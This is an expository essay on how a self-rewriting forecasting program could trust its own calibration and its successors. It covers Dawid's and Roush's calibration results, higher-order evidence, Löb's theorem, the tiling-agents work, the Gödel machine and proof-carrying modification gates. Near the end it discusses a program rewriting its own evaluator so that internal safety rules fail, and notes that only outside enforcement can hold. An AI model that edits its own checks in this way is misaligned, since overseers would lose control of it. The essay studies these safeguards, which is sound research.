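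The anti-inductive reasoner passes this test because its judgment of itself does depend on its record. But the dependence is reversed, so as long as its method keeps failing, it keeps expecting the method to succeed. Yudkowsky's reply therefore holds only for faults that the reasoner can still recognise. An overconfident program can discover its overconfidence, because it can count its successes correctly even if it forecasts elections badly. An anti-inductive program will draw the wrong conclusion from the same count, so somebody else has to repair it.

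### A forecaster who is certain of being calibrated

A theorem in Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) implies that a perfectly coherent forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast would see no need to check their own reliability.

Each day, a forecaster gives a probability to an event whose outcome will be known the next day. All the probabilities come from one overall distribution, which the forecaster updates by conditionalisation. We can select a set of days by any rule that uses only information available before each outcome, such as "every day on which the forecast was close to 80%". Dawid proved that the forecaster gives probability 1 to the claim that, if the rule selects infinitely many days, the gap between the average forecast on those days and the proportion of events that occur will shrink to zero. The rule can't use the outcomes, because we could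 then select only the days on which the event didn't happen.

The proof treats the forecaster's errors as winnings in a fair game. Each error is the outcome, 1 or 0, minus the forecast. By the forecaster's own probabilities, the expected error each day is zero, whatever has happened before. No error is larger than 1, so the average error over a long run of chosen days almost certainly tends to zero. Over 500 forecasts of 80%, the forecaster expects about 400 of the events to occur, with a standard deviation of about 9.

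Suppose only 350 occur. The forecaster would have put the probability of a result this bad or worse at less than one in ten million. Yet the theorem still applies to later forecasts, so the forecaster remains certain that they will be calibrated. The forecaster also cannot coherently lower the next 80% to 70% because of the bad record, since the 80% already takes that record into account. Dawid concludes that anyone who wants to recalibrate forecasts of this kind is incoherent.

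Dawid counted it against coherence that a coherent forecaster must treat miscalibration as impossible. Real forecasters are rarely perfectly calibrated, and he thought no realistic one would rule miscalibration out. He recommended that forecasters treat their own probabilities like those of an outside statistical system, which people use while it seems to work and replace when its record is poor. He admitted that this is incoherent and may not improve the forecasts. He left open whether a coherent distribution could include monitoring of its own calibration, but Oakes (1985) showed that none can.

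Joseph Kadane, in a comment published with Dawid's article, doubted that the theorem describes anyone, because a coherent forecaster must settle in advance how every possible piece of news, including theories nobody has thought of yet, would change every forecast. Kadane added that coherence is a mild requirement. Someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is coherent, even though some of those forecasts will soon turn out to be wrong.

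The theorem also requires prompt feedback. Suppose the program has 500 questions open at once, most of which depend on whether there is a recession. It can coherently give each one 80% while expecting either nearly all or very few to come true, and it should then doubt its calibration.

Routine A falls outside the theorem for a simpler reason: it averages five estimates without using its own record. When the program combines A's output with that record, it adds information that A left out. The program can treat A's 0.8 as an instrument reading and adopt 0.7 as its credence without holding two credences in the same claim. Dawid's conclusion applies again to A and the correction if together they are coherent and get prompt feedback.

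### Correcting forecasts from the record

The correction takes four steps.

1. Save every forecast before anyone knows the outcome.
2. Record each outcome from a source that does not depend on A.
3. Group the forecasts by stated credence, and find the proportion in each group that came true.
4. Move future forecasts in each group towards that proportion, further for large groups than for small ones.

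The second step guards against a mistake called bootstrapping. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a doctor who has evidence that he is unreliable, but who marks his past diagnoses as correct whenever he feels confident of them. This gives him an excellent record, and he concludes that he is reliable after all. The program would make the same mistake if it let A decide whether a ceasefire that A had forecast had held.

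Suppose the program's record looks like this.

| Stated credence | Resolved forecasts | Came true | Frequency | Standard error | Corrected credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 300 | 171 | 57% | 2.9 points | 57% |
| 80% | 500 | 350 | 70% | 2.0 points | 71% |
| 95% | 40 | 33 | 82.5% | 6.0 points | 89% |

If a proportion f of n forecasts came true, the standard error of f is √(f(1 − f)/n). For the 80% group this is √(0.7 × 0.3/500), or about 2 points. The stated 80% is nearly five standard errors above the observed 70%, so bad luck is not a plausible explanation.

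The corrected credences in the last column are calculated with Carnap's device, which here means adding to each group 50 imaginary forecasts that came true exactly as often as A stated. For the 80% group, the result is (350 + 40)/(500 + 50), or 71%. The imaginary forecasts make little difference in a group of 500, where the program could simply use the observed 70%. They matter more in a group of 40, and most in a group of one. Without them, if the only 95% forecast so far had come true, the program would correct every later 95% to 100%. Lewis found λ = 0 unacceptable because it leads to the same jump to certainty.

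Without the correction, at a credence of 0.8, the program would pay $75 for a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true, for an expected profit of $5. Given its record, it would actually lose $5 on average. The correction improves the Brier score only slightly, from 0.22 to 0.21 per forecast, and does not help A tell likely events from unlikely ones.

The standard error is reliable only if the outcomes are independent. If the 500 questions came in 50 batches of ten, and all questions in a batch always resolved the same way, they would carry no more information than 50 independent questions. The standard error would rise to about 6.5 points, and the stated 80% would be only about one and a half standard errors from the observed 70%.

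### Roush's rule and its difficulties

In 2009 the philosopher Sherrilyn Roush defended this kind of correction as a requirement of rationality. Let PR stand for objective probability, such as a long-run tendency. A reasoner's calibration curve for a claim q gives the objective probability y of q when the reasoner's credence in q is x:

PR(q | Cr(q) = x) = y

Roush's rule, which she calls Cal, is

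Cr(q | Cr(q) = x and PR(q | Cr(q) = x) = y) = y

Your credence in a claim should be y on the supposition that your credence in it is x and that claims like it have an objective probability of y when your credence in them is x. A reasoner who learns both facts and conditionalises on them ends with a credence of y. Roush calls this step Re-Cal. If x is 0.8 and y is 0.7, the reasoner's credence falls from 0.8 to 0.7.

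Her derivation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, needs few assumptions. The two suppositions together seem to imply that the objective probability of q is y. Lewis's Principal Principle requires credences to match what one takes the objective probabilities to be. Cal follows from this principle and coherence, and Re-Cal follows from Cal and conditionalisation.

The rule can also raise confidence. If a program's 0.9 forecasts come true 95% of the time, the program should raise them to 0.95. A's evidence about q still matters because it determines x, which determines the point on the curve that applies.

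Correcting credences one at a time can break the probability axioms. Suppose the program gives three election candidates 80%, 10% and 10% chances of winning. Its 80% forecasts come true 70% of the time, and its 10% forecasts come true 10% of the time. The corrected credences are 70%, 10% and 10%, which add up to only 90%, although one of the three must win.

Re-Cal itself doesn't have this flaw, because it is a case of conditionalisation, and conditionalising coherent credences always gives coherent ones. The flaw comes from taking the three figures from different groups of past forecasts. The program should instead use the results of past contests where it gave 80%, 10% and 10%. If there are too few of those, it could keep the 70% and divide the other 30% equally. Scaling all three figures up until they total 100% would raise the leader to 78% and undo most of the correction.

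Another difficulty is the choice of reference class, the set of past cases used for comparison. Suppose 200 of the 500 forecasts were about elections and 300 were about prices. If 160 of the election forecasts and 190 of the price forecasts came true, the frequencies are 80% and 63%. The program's election forecasts then need no correction, and the overall frequency of 70% is wrong for both subjects. Narrower classes are more relevant but smaller, so their frequencies are less certain. If 9 of 12 forecasts about oil came true, the frequency is 75%, with a standard error of over 12 points. For "B will forecast better than A", the relevant class is past claims about rewrites, of which the program may have almost none.

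Roush replies that a calibration curve belongs to a particular claim and a particular reasoner. Track records, methods and circumstances are all evidence about the curve, but no one could gather enough to be certain of it. A reasoner should therefore spread its credence over several possible curves. For a question about how an election will affect the oil price, the program might give equal weight to its 80% record on elections and its 63% record on prices, and arrive at 72%. The program then doesn't have to choose a single reference class, but it still has to choose the weights. Dawid warns that a satisfactory overall curve does not guarantee calibration on every subset of days. For example, a forecaster can be right about how often it rains overall but wrong about how often it rains on the day after rain.

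Finally, the correcting process may itself be unreliable. The program could record its corrected forecasts and correct those too, but then it would need a record of the second correction, and so on without end. Roush proposes treating evidence about one's reliability like any other evidence and weighting it in proportion to its quality. Misleading evidence will then be outweighed in the long run unless the world is systematically deceptive, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that in some cases this will take much longer than our lifetimes.

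The program can get an answer sooner by estimating the correction from one half of its record and testing it on the other. Suppose 177 of the first 250 forecasts came true and 173 of the last 250 did. Based on the first half, the program would correct 80% to 71%. In the second half, 69% of the forecasts came true, with a standard error of about 3 points. Any error left in the correction is too small for this test to detect, so the program has no basis for a second correction, though a larger record might reveal an error. The test also assumes that A stays the same, and guarantees that hold while the process changes require different methods.

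### Believing that one is usually wrong

A's record would be worse than unreliable if 80% of the claims to which A gave probability 0.9 turned out to be false. Egan and Elga (2005), in *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, distinguish a faculty that tracks the truth poorly from one that tends to be wrong, and argue that the two require very different responses. A faculty of the second kind makes its owner an anti-expert, like the successor with the sign error.

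Egan and Elga hold that a rational person can't believe that they are currently an anti-expert. In the simplest case, you are an anti-expert about a claim if you believe it and it is false, or you don't believe it and it is true. Suppose you believe that it is raining, and know that you do. You would then be an anti-expert about the rain only if it were not raining, so believing that you are one would contradict your belief that it is raining.

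The same holds for credences. If a coherent program knows that its credence in a claim is 0.9, its credence that it is on the wrong side of the question must be 0.1, its credence that the claim is false. This figure can never exceed 0.5, so over 100 questions the program can't expect to be on the wrong side of more than 50.

You can believe that someone else is an anti-expert. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemic Self-Respect*, recounts Egan and Elga's example of a geologist, Professor X, who reads the track record of a Professor Z and reasonably concludes that Z's geological opinions are highly inaccurate. She then discovers that she is Z. Egan and Elga advise her to change her opinions so that she is no longer an anti-expert.

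A merely unreliable faculty calls for less confidence and more openness to correction. Another of their examples is a man whose memory for students' names is failing. He is 99% sure that a student is called Sarah, but lowers this to 90% to allow for his failing memory. He then hears someone call her Kate. If this is twenty times as likely when she isn't Sarah as when she is, his confidence falls from 90% to 31%. It would have fallen only from 99% to 83% if he hadn't allowed for his memory.

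The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this account leaves out the reason for the change. Professor X has no reason to revise her current beliefs if she thinks only that she *used to be* an anti-expert, and she is incoherent if she thinks she *is* one now. Roush's rule avoids this dilemma by letting her compare her credences with objective probabilities. She can coherently suspect that claims she holds with credence 0.9 have an objective probability of 0.2, provided she is at least slightly unsure of her credence or her reliability. The Principal Principle then gives her a reason to lower her credence to 0.2.

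The forecasting program can avoid this problem more easily. The statement "When A outputs 0.9, the claim is false four times in five" is about A, so the program can assign it full credence and adopt a credence of 0.2 in the claim, as long as it doesn't take A's output as its own credence.

The argument against self-ascribed anti-expertise assumes that you know your own credences, which people often don't. In Christensen's example, psychologists tell you that you, like most people, probably have a credence of around 0.0001 that you are the Messiah. Millions of people have such a credence and at most one of them is right, so if you have it, the chance that you are the Messiah is below one in a million, and you should regard your credence as too high. Bommarito (2010), in *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, also argues that real people can become more rational by thinking of themselves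 as anti-experts.

### When evidence about oneself should change one's mind

A reasoner often gets a warning about its reliability but has no track record to measure that reliability by. Philosophers call such a warning higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about whether one has reasoned well. They disagree about whether it should lower one's confidence in a conclusion that one reached correctly.

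Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, argues that evidence of your own unreliability should lower your confidence in a conclusion, even if you reasoned correctly. Suppose you are told that all bulls are fierce and that Ferdinand is not a fierce bull, and you correctly infer that Ferdinand is not a bull. You then learn that your coffee contained a drug that makes 80% of people get nearly all such puzzles wrong while feeling perfectly normal. Christensen thinks your confidence should drop dramatically, even if you are among the 20% who are immune. Since your premises still entail your answer, he concludes that you have to at least partly set aside a conclusive reason.

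You can't safely conclude that you are immune to the drug on the grounds that your answer is correct and the drug would have led you to a wrong one. This argument doesn't assume its conclusion, but people whom the drug has affected can give it just as confidently. Christensen also notes that the force of evidence about the drug depends on who you are. A friend who knows about your coffee but drank none of it can remain certain of the answer.

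Elga takes a similar view of disagreement. Suppose two friends with equally good records work out their shares of a restaurant bill, and one gets $43 and the other $45. Each should judge the chance of being right without relying on their own calculation of this bill, and so should give both answers about equal credence. If each stood by their own figure instead, they could count every disagreement as the other's mistake, and after ten such dinners each would seem to have evidence that the other is worse at arithmetic.

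Brian Weatherson resists this conclusion. He argues that a rule of rationality still applies to you when you have evidence that you broke it, so if your premises entail that Ferdinand is not a bull, you should believe it, with or without the drug. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio argues that in this position you are subject to conflicting rules, since you should follow your evidence and should also allow for having failed to follow it. A perfectly general rule for settling such conflicts leads to paradox, because you could also get evidence that you had misapplied that rule.

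Many of Michael Titelbaum's opponents accept that it is irrational to hold a belief while thinking that rationality forbids it. Titelbaum argues from this principle that false beliefs about what rationality requires must also be irrational. On his view, no warning can make it rational to think that a sound inference is unsound.

Both sides face awkward cases. Suppose a pilot at 10,500 feet calculates that she has enough fuel to reach a more distant airport, then remembers that thin air can impair her reasoning. Sophie Horowitz points out that if the pilot stays confident about the fuel while conceding that her evidence may not support it, she has to think she reached the truth by luck. She might even have to count herself lucky to be short of oxygen, since clear thinking would have led her to a false belief. Titelbaum avoids this result by forbidding her to combine that confidence with that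 doubt, but a pilot who really is impaired can't tell that his advice to stand firm doesn't apply to her.

The case of Anton and Ana, from Paulina Sliwa and Horowitz, is a problem for the other side. Anton and Ana draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence, and Anton is right about what it supports. Both then learn that people in their condition reason correctly only 60% of the time. If each should now be 60% confident in their own conclusion, Anton should be no more confident than Ana, even though he reasoned better. Sliwa and Horowitz answer that both should be 60% confident in *Anton's* conclusion, because the evidence supports it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Ana can't follow this advice, because she doesn't know that she is the one who made the mistake.

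The choice is easier for the forecasting program than for Anton. Suppose 1,000 runs each reach a conclusion with 95% confidence and then get the same warning, and 600 of the conclusions are true. The average Brier penalty is 0.36 if every run stays at 95%, but 0.24 if every run drops to 60%. The 600 correct runs would score better at 95%, but the program can't determine during a run whether it is one of them. Weatherson may still be right about what each run's evidence supports. But a program that writes its own rules has to choose one rule for all 1,000 runs, so it should choose to drop to 60%.

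The program may also be able to restore the confidence that correct runs lose through the reduction. Christensen's drugged reasoner would have to ask someone else to check a conclusion about the dose for a critical patient. The program can give the same evidence to an intact copy of A, stored before the suspected fault. The warning about the faulty run gives that copy no reason to lower its confidence.

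## Proving that a changed reasoner can be trusted

B has never run on live questions, and no track record can make the forecasting program certain that B will do well, but a proof could, if the program can find one. Suppose again that the program and B both rewrite themselves only when they have a proof in F that the rewrite is an improvement. Löb's theorem is then an obstacle to the program approving B.

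### Löb's theorem

□φ means "F has a proof of φ". Löb's theorem is that if F proves □φ → φ, then F proves φ. It holds for any F that includes a modest amount of arithmetic, and its derivation uses three facts about proofs in F.

- **Fact 1.** If F proves φ, then F proves □φ, because checking a proof is mechanical arithmetic.
- **Fact 2.** F proves that □(φ → ψ) and □φ together imply □ψ, because joining the two proofs gives a proof of ψ.
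- **Fact 3.** F proves that □φ implies □□φ, because the argument for fact 1 is itself simple enough to be a proof in F.

Gödel's method of coding sentences as numbers also gives, for any φ, a sentence L such that F proves "L if and only if (□L → φ)". L is the sentence "If F proves this sentence, then φ." Suppose that F proves □φ → φ.

1. F proves L → (□L → φ), which is half of the equivalence.
2. F proves □(L → (□L → φ)), by fact 1.
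3. F proves □L → □(□L → φ), by fact 2.
4. F proves □L → (□□L → □φ), by fact 2 again.
5. F proves □L → □□L, by fact 3.
6. F proves □L → □φ, from steps 4 and 5.
7. F proves □L → φ, from step 6 and the supposition.
8. F proves L, from step 7 and the other half of the equivalence.
9. F proves □L, by fact 1.
10. F proves φ, from steps 7 and 9.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case where φ is the sentence 0 = 1. The supposition then amounts to F proving its own consistency, and the conclusion is that F proves 0 = 1.

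### Why the program can't approve its own design

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent with a default action (such as doing nothing), a suggester and a verifier. The suggester is clever but not fully trusted. It proposes another action, along with a proof in F that this action has at least as much expected utility as the default. If the verifier finds the proof valid, the agent takes the proposed action, and otherwise it takes the default. One action the suggester can propose is that the agent rewrite itself.

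Suppose that the forecasting program has this design, that utility runs from 0 to 1, and that doing nothing today has an expected utility of 0.70. The suggester proposes switching to B, which has its own default, its own suggester and a verifier for proofs in F. There is a 2% chance that the switch goes wrong and B never runs as written, in which case the utility is 0. There is a 49% chance that B will face a calm market, where its default would give 0.80, and a 49% chance that it will face a volatile one, where its default would give 0.70. B's default alone therefore gives the switch an expected utility of 0.49 × 0.80 + 0.49 × 0.70 = 0.735. We still have to show that B's suggester will not make things worse.

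Here, an action is "good" if its expected utility in the market that B faces is at least as high as that of B's default. The program could then use the following argument.

1. B takes either its default or an action that comes with a valid proof in F that the action is good.
2. B's default is good, because it is exactly as good as itself.
3. If F proves that an action is good, then it is good.
4. Every action that B takes is therefore good.
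5. Switching to B is therefore worth at least 0.735, which is more than 0.70.

The program can establish line 1 by reading B's code, and line 2 is trivial. Line 3 is the claim that F is sound, at least about which actions are good. For any particular action, this claim has the form □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, if F proved line 3, it would also prove that every action is good, including deleting all the program's records. As Fallenstein and Soares point out, B's default would then have to be the worst of all possible policies. If F doesn't prove line 3, the program can't use the argument even to approve an exact copy of itself. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this difficulty, the Löbian obstacle, in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013).

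Relaxing the rule would let the program approve B, but the relaxed rule would permit every action. Suppose an action is acceptable if it is good or if F proves that it is acceptable, and the program and B may take any action that F proves acceptable. The program can then approve B without line 3, because an action that F proves acceptable is acceptable by definition. But this means that F proves "if F proves that the action is acceptable, then it is acceptable" for every action. By Löb's theorem, F then proves every action acceptable.

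### Choices the program can't foresee

The program would not need line 3 if it had access to B's proofs. It could run B's suggester once on a calm market and once on a volatile one. If each run produced a valid proof, both proofs would be in F, so F would prove directly that both actions are good. The obstacle appears only because the program has to approve B before B has found its proofs.

Checking every case in advance works for two possible markets, but if the news that B reads consists of 100 yes-or-no facts, there are about 10³⁰ cases. Checking even one case means running B's search, which may take too much computation if B will run on faster hardware or is meant to spend a month on a problem that the program has no time for.

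The proof therefore has to concern an abstract property of the successor, as Fallenstein and Soares argue in *Vingean Reflection*. The article *Vingean reflection* gives the corresponding rule in work on self-modifying agents, that the successor's actions should be mentioned only inside quantifiers such as "for every action that B takes". The rule allows "B never takes a non-default action without a valid proof" but not "B will raise its oil forecast to 0.8 on Tuesday". The program can verify the first statement from the short piece of code that connects B's verifier to its outputs, however complicated the suggester is.

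Such a statement covers proofs that nobody has seen yet. To infer "B will be right" from "B will have a proof", the program needs the premise that the proofs B finds have true conclusions.

### The procrastination paradox

If a designer adds line 3 to F as an axiom, the resulting contradiction could matter in practice straight away, as Fallenstein and Soares show with an example. An agent wants a button pressed but doesn't care when. Each day it either presses the button or waits, and if it waits, the same code faces the same choice the next day. It waits whenever it can prove that the button will still get pressed, and otherwise presses it.

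On the first day, the agent considers waiting. It reasons that tomorrow it will either press the button or wait because it has found a proof that the button will get pressed anyway. With line 3 as an axiom, it can conclude that what that proof shows is true. The button gets pressed in both cases, so the agent has proved that it can safely wait. It repeats this argument every day and so never presses the button.

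If F is ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, the agent can't infer that the conclusion of tomorrow's proof is true. It therefore can't use this argument to justify waiting, and it presses the button. For this reason, Fallenstein and Soares describe the Löbian obstacle as the way the procrastination paradox is solved in ZFC. Fixing the obstacle could easily bring the paradox back.

The paradox doesn't depend on the details of formal proof, because the agent's mistake is to rely on its successor's reasoning while that successor relies on the next one's, and so on without end. Fallenstein and Soares report that the paradox arises in almost the same form when a system uses probabilities instead of proofs. *A simple model of the Löbstacle* describes the resulting dilemma for designers, which is that the strongest remedies for the obstacle are inconsistent and weaker ones can let the agent procrastinate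 indefinitely.

### Successors with weaker theories

The simplest way around the obstacle is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let F₀ be ZFC. Let F₁ be F₀ with added axioms that whatever F₀ proves is true, let F₂ extend F₁ in the same way, and so on. No theory in the series has its own soundness among its axioms, so Löb's theorem is not an obstacle. A program that uses F₇ can prove line 3 for a successor that uses F₆, which completes the argument for approving the successor. Fallenstein and Soares note that every Fₙ is consistent if ZFC is consistent with the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal, a very large kind of infinite set.

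Each rewrite lowers the level, however. The first successor uses F₆, the second F₅, and the seventh F₀, which can't justify any further rewrite by this argument. A program that starts with F₇ and rewrites itself once a month has to stop after seven months. Starting with F₁₀₀₀ only delays this. Even a program whose theory contains all the finite levels must pick a particular Fₙ for its successor, after which only n rewrites remain. Larger infinite levels don't help, because the levels are ordinal numbers, and every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

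The successors also lose mathematical ability. Suppose F₀ is ordinary arithmetic instead of ZFC. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones by a fixed rule. Every strategy eventually kills every hydra. F₀ proves this for hydras of any given height but not for all heights at once. F₁ proves it for all heights, because it proves that F₀ has a proof for each height and that whatever F₀ proves is true. A successor that moves from F₁ down to F₀ can no longer prove the general result.

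The series does limit procrastination. If the agent with the button starts with F₇ and each day's program uses the next theory down, it can justify waiting for seven days. On the eighth day it has only F₀, so it presses the button.

### Theories that never run out

An endless series of theories, numbered upwards, could allow unlimited rewrites. F₀ would assert the soundness of F₁, F₁ would assert the soundness of F₂, and so on. No theory would assert its own soundness.

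F₀ would then be inconsistent. The theories differ only in their numbering, so adding 1 to every index turns a proof in F₀ into a proof in F₁. F₀ can prove this, and so proves that F₁ proves every ordinary statement that F₀ proves. F₀ also proves that whatever F₁ proves is true. It therefore proves its own soundness for ordinary statements, which no consistent theory of this kind can do.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff block this argument by adding a condition to the axioms. Fₙ asserts the soundness of Fₙ₊₁ only if n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. Presumably no number does. A mechanical check can confirm this for any given n, so each program can rely on the next one's theory. But F₀ can't prove that *no number at all* encodes such a proof, so it can't renumber proofs in general. With this condition in place, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff could show that F₀ is consistent. A program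 using F₀ can approve a successor using F₁, which can approve one using F₂, and so on, with every theory including ordinary arithmetic.

However, F₀ proves that ZFC is inconsistent, which is almost certainly false. It proves that if no number encoded a contradiction in ZFC, F₀ itself would be inconsistent, and it follows that some number does encode one. A program using F₀ could therefore agree to postpone its work until a search for a contradiction in ZFC succeeds. The program also falls into the procrastination paradox. On day n it can check the condition for n, rely on tomorrow's proof that waiting is safe, and wait. This works for every n, so the button is never pressed, even though the theories are consistent.

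In 2013, Fallenstein found an infinite series of theories that prove only truths. Each theory Fₙ asserts that the next, Fₙ₊₁, is sound, but only for statements of the form "for every number m, ψ(m)", where a computer can check ψ(m) for each m. Fallenstein and Soares give the example that, at every time, the AI has not yet destroyed the world. If a statement of this form is false, some finite check will expose it. "The button will eventually get pressed" does not have this form, because no finite wait can prove it false. The agent therefore can't rely on its successor's proof that the button will get pressed, and the argument for waiting fails.

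Fallenstein and Soares show that this restriction still allows the comparison that matters to the forecasting program if later rewards count for less. That comparison is whether B will do at least as well as the default over an unlimited future. Suppose that each day's utility is between 0 and 1 and the days have weights 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. After four days, the remaining weights add up to 1/8. If B's weighted total by then is 1.2 and the default's is 1.4, B can reach at most 1.325, so it is certain to do worse. Whenever B is worse than the default, some finite comparison will show it. B is therefore at least as good as the default exactly when no finite comparison shows it to be worse, and a statement of that form is permitted.

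With this change, an agent can justify an indefinite series of rewrites without using an unsound theory. It still needs a computable definition of the expected utility of each action on each future day. A program can have such a definition for a simulated market, but for the real oil market it would have only a computable model, and its proofs would be about that model.

### One theory for every successor

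A second device in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper, parametric polymorphism, allows a program and all its successors to use the very same theory. It adds to arithmetic a symbol κ, which stands for some natural number, without any axiom that fixes which one. Call the enlarged theory F_κ. Its new axioms all have the form

If κ > 0 and F_κ proves φ, then φ holds with κ − 1 in place of κ.

If φ is 0 = 1, the axiom amounts to "if κ > 0, then F_κ is consistent". Since F_κ can't prove that κ > 0, it doesn't prove its own consistency, and Löb's theorem can't be used to derive a contradiction.

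We can also see from outside that the axioms are true for every value of κ. At κ = 0 they are trivially true, because their condition fails. Suppose they are true at κ = 5. Then everything F_κ proves is true at κ = 5, which is what the new axioms mean at κ = 6. The same step leads from 6 to 7, and so on.

Suppose that the program and B both act only on a proof in F_κ that the action is safe for κ steps. The program can approve B by considering two cases. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. If κ is above 0, B's proof that its action is safe for κ steps implies, by the new axiom, that the action is safe for κ − 1 steps. Switching to B adds one step, so if the program can show that this step is also safe, F_κ proves in both cases that switching to B is safe for κ steps. B can approve its own successor in the same way, so the proof system doesn't get weaker with each successor.

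An observer outside the system, who knows that κ could be any number, can infer that the whole line of programs is safe for 1,000 steps or a million. The program itself can't conclude outright that B will be safe for 1,000 steps, because F_κ doesn't prove that κ is at least 1,000. It is also unclear what κ would represent to a program that reasons with F_κ. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offered both devices to show that a way round the obstacle exists, without recommending either theory as a real agent's set of beliefs. Agents that maximise expected utility instead of requiring proofs need separate results.

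### The Gödel machine

The best-known design for a program that rewrites itself only with a proof is Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, restate it in detail. The machine starts with a problem solver, which acts in the world, and a proof searcher, which runs alongside it. The searcher works from axioms that describe the hardware, the rewards, the environment, the machine's initial state, and the rules for handling probabilities and strings of symbols. A final group of axioms defines utility as the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life. The searcher looks for a rewrite, a time t, and a proof that

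utility if the machine starts the rewrite at t > utility if it doesn't

If the checker validates the proof before time t, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace all of its software, including the proof searcher. The clock and the input channel are the only parts the rewrite cannot change.

The right-hand side of the inequality covers everything the machine would otherwise go on to do, including later rewrites. Suppose that B would add 40 points to the machine's lifetime reward but would delete the proof searcher, which would otherwise find a rewrite tomorrow that adds 55. The inequality is then false for B, so a machine with true axioms can't prove it and keeps searching. Schmidhuber proved that every switch the machine makes is globally optimal in the sense that starting the rewrite now has higher utility than leaving the searcher to find an alternative later. The theorem doesn't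 imply that the new software is the best possible, or that the machine will ever switch.

The theorem assumes that utility is formalisable and that the axioms are consistent. The guarantee also requires the axioms' consequences for utility to be true. Zhang and colleagues say that consistency makes the proof a true comparison of utilities, but a consistent theory can still prove falsehoods. For example, an axiom that oil prices never fall on two days running might contradict nothing else in the machine, which could then prove that a ruinous rewrite is an improvement.

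A common objection is that the machine will rarely find a useful proof. Its searcher tries programs that generate proofs, and halves a program's share of the time for every extra bit of length. If the shortest program that produces a useful proof is 30 bits long and runs for one second, the search may take about 2³⁰ seconds, or 34 years. At 100 bits it may take 4 × 10²² years. Schmidhuber showed that this search is optimal up to a constant factor, but that factor is what makes the search so slow here. A designer can reduce it by giving the searcher useful subroutines, which make the right program shorter.

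The Löbian obstacle adds two difficulties. Fallenstein and Soares point out that a Gödel machine can't prove the consistency of a successor that checks proofs in the same theory, so it can't use the earlier argument to show that the left-hand side of the inequality is high enough. The second difficulty is with the right-hand side, because a machine that doesn't switch keeps running its present searcher, whose theory it can't prove consistent. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so for all the machine can prove, its searcher might find a contradiction, use it to "prove" that some superb rewrite is an improvement, and install it. The machine therefore can't prove that staying as it is would be worse than switching. It could avoid the first difficulty by moving to a weaker theory at each rewrite, but Fallenstein and Soares consider this undesirable.

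Some rewrites are much easier to prove things about than others. Fallenstein and Soares regard formal logic as a poor tool for reasoning about the physical environment but a natural one for reasoning about source code. Suppose the forecasting program finds a faster way to average its five estimates. It can prove, without any axioms about oil or elections, that the new code always returns the same number as the old code and takes fewer steps. Proving that B's new weighting will improve the forecasts would require strong assumptions about next year's news. Recent systems named after the Gödel machine use tests instead of proofs to judge this kind of change.

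### A claimed equivalence with the Gödel machine

Zhang and colleagues propose a different route to reliable self-improvement. They conjecture that a system can keep improving itself without outside help only if it can simulate its own operation and use the results to choose modifications, a requirement they call the introspection threshold. Their formal model is a program that obtains its own source code, simulates itself for at most T steps, evaluates the simulation and outputs modified code. Such a program exists because, by Kleene's second recursion theorem, a program can use its own source code as data.

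Zhang and colleagues also claim that these programs are equivalent to Gödel machines and inherit their optimality. The equivalence holds only if the evaluator is replaced with a checker that accepts a rewrite only with a proof of Schmidhuber's inequality, and the modifier is replaced with Schmidhuber's proof searcher. They then call the two machines' conditions for accepting a rewrite "definitionally equal". The result shows that one can build a Gödel machine in their framework, one stage of simulation at a time. It gives no guarantee about a program with another evaluator, such as a language model that edits its own instructions and keeps the edits that seem to help.

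The definition of equivalence also leaves out time. Two machines count as equivalent if they start with the same code, make the same rewrites in the same order and respond to the same inputs in the same way between rewrites. But simulating a program usually takes longer than running it. If it takes ten times as long, a proof that meets its deadline in the simulation may arrive too late in the real world, and the machine loses the rewards it could have earned in the meantime. Since Schmidhuber's inequality compares utilities at a particular time, the optimality result carries over only if the simulation adds no time or the axioms account for the time it adds.

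Zhang and colleagues write that a program whose simulation is bounded to T steps gives up global optimality and approaches it only as T grows without limit. They also say that their construction avoids the Löbian obstacle because it needs only approximate trust in its successor over T steps. Both remarks fit the original program, which judges rewrites by their effects within T steps. The version that matches the Gödel machine needs proofs about its whole lifetime, so it inherits both the optimality theorem and the Löbian obstacle.

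Their other results don't depend on the equivalence. One is that a program of their kind can reach any source code through some sequence of self-modifications. The proof uses an evaluator that accepts every change, so it doesn't show that a program with a strict evaluator would take such a path. But the program can also rewrite its evaluator. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no safety rule inside the program is guaranteed to survive, and that an unconditional rule must be enforced by something outside the program that the program can't change.

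### Proofs attached to each change

A small external proof checker could provide that enforcement. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) proposes letting a system modify itself freely as long as every modification carries a proof. The paper is about reflection in programming, the ability of a running program to inspect and change itself. Languages from the 1980s and 1990s allowed a program to alter even the interpreter that ran it. This made programs very hard to reason about, since the meaning of code could change while it ran, and most language designers turned to more restricted methods.

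Amin thinks another attempt is justified now that proof checkers are practical for large systems and language models can propose a modification together with a proof. In her scheme, a proposer (a person, a language model or a search procedure) submits a change to the system along with evidence. A gate checks the evidence against a stated policy and admits or rejects the change. The proposer can be as unreliable as Fallenstein and Soares's suggester, because only the gate needs to be trustworthy.

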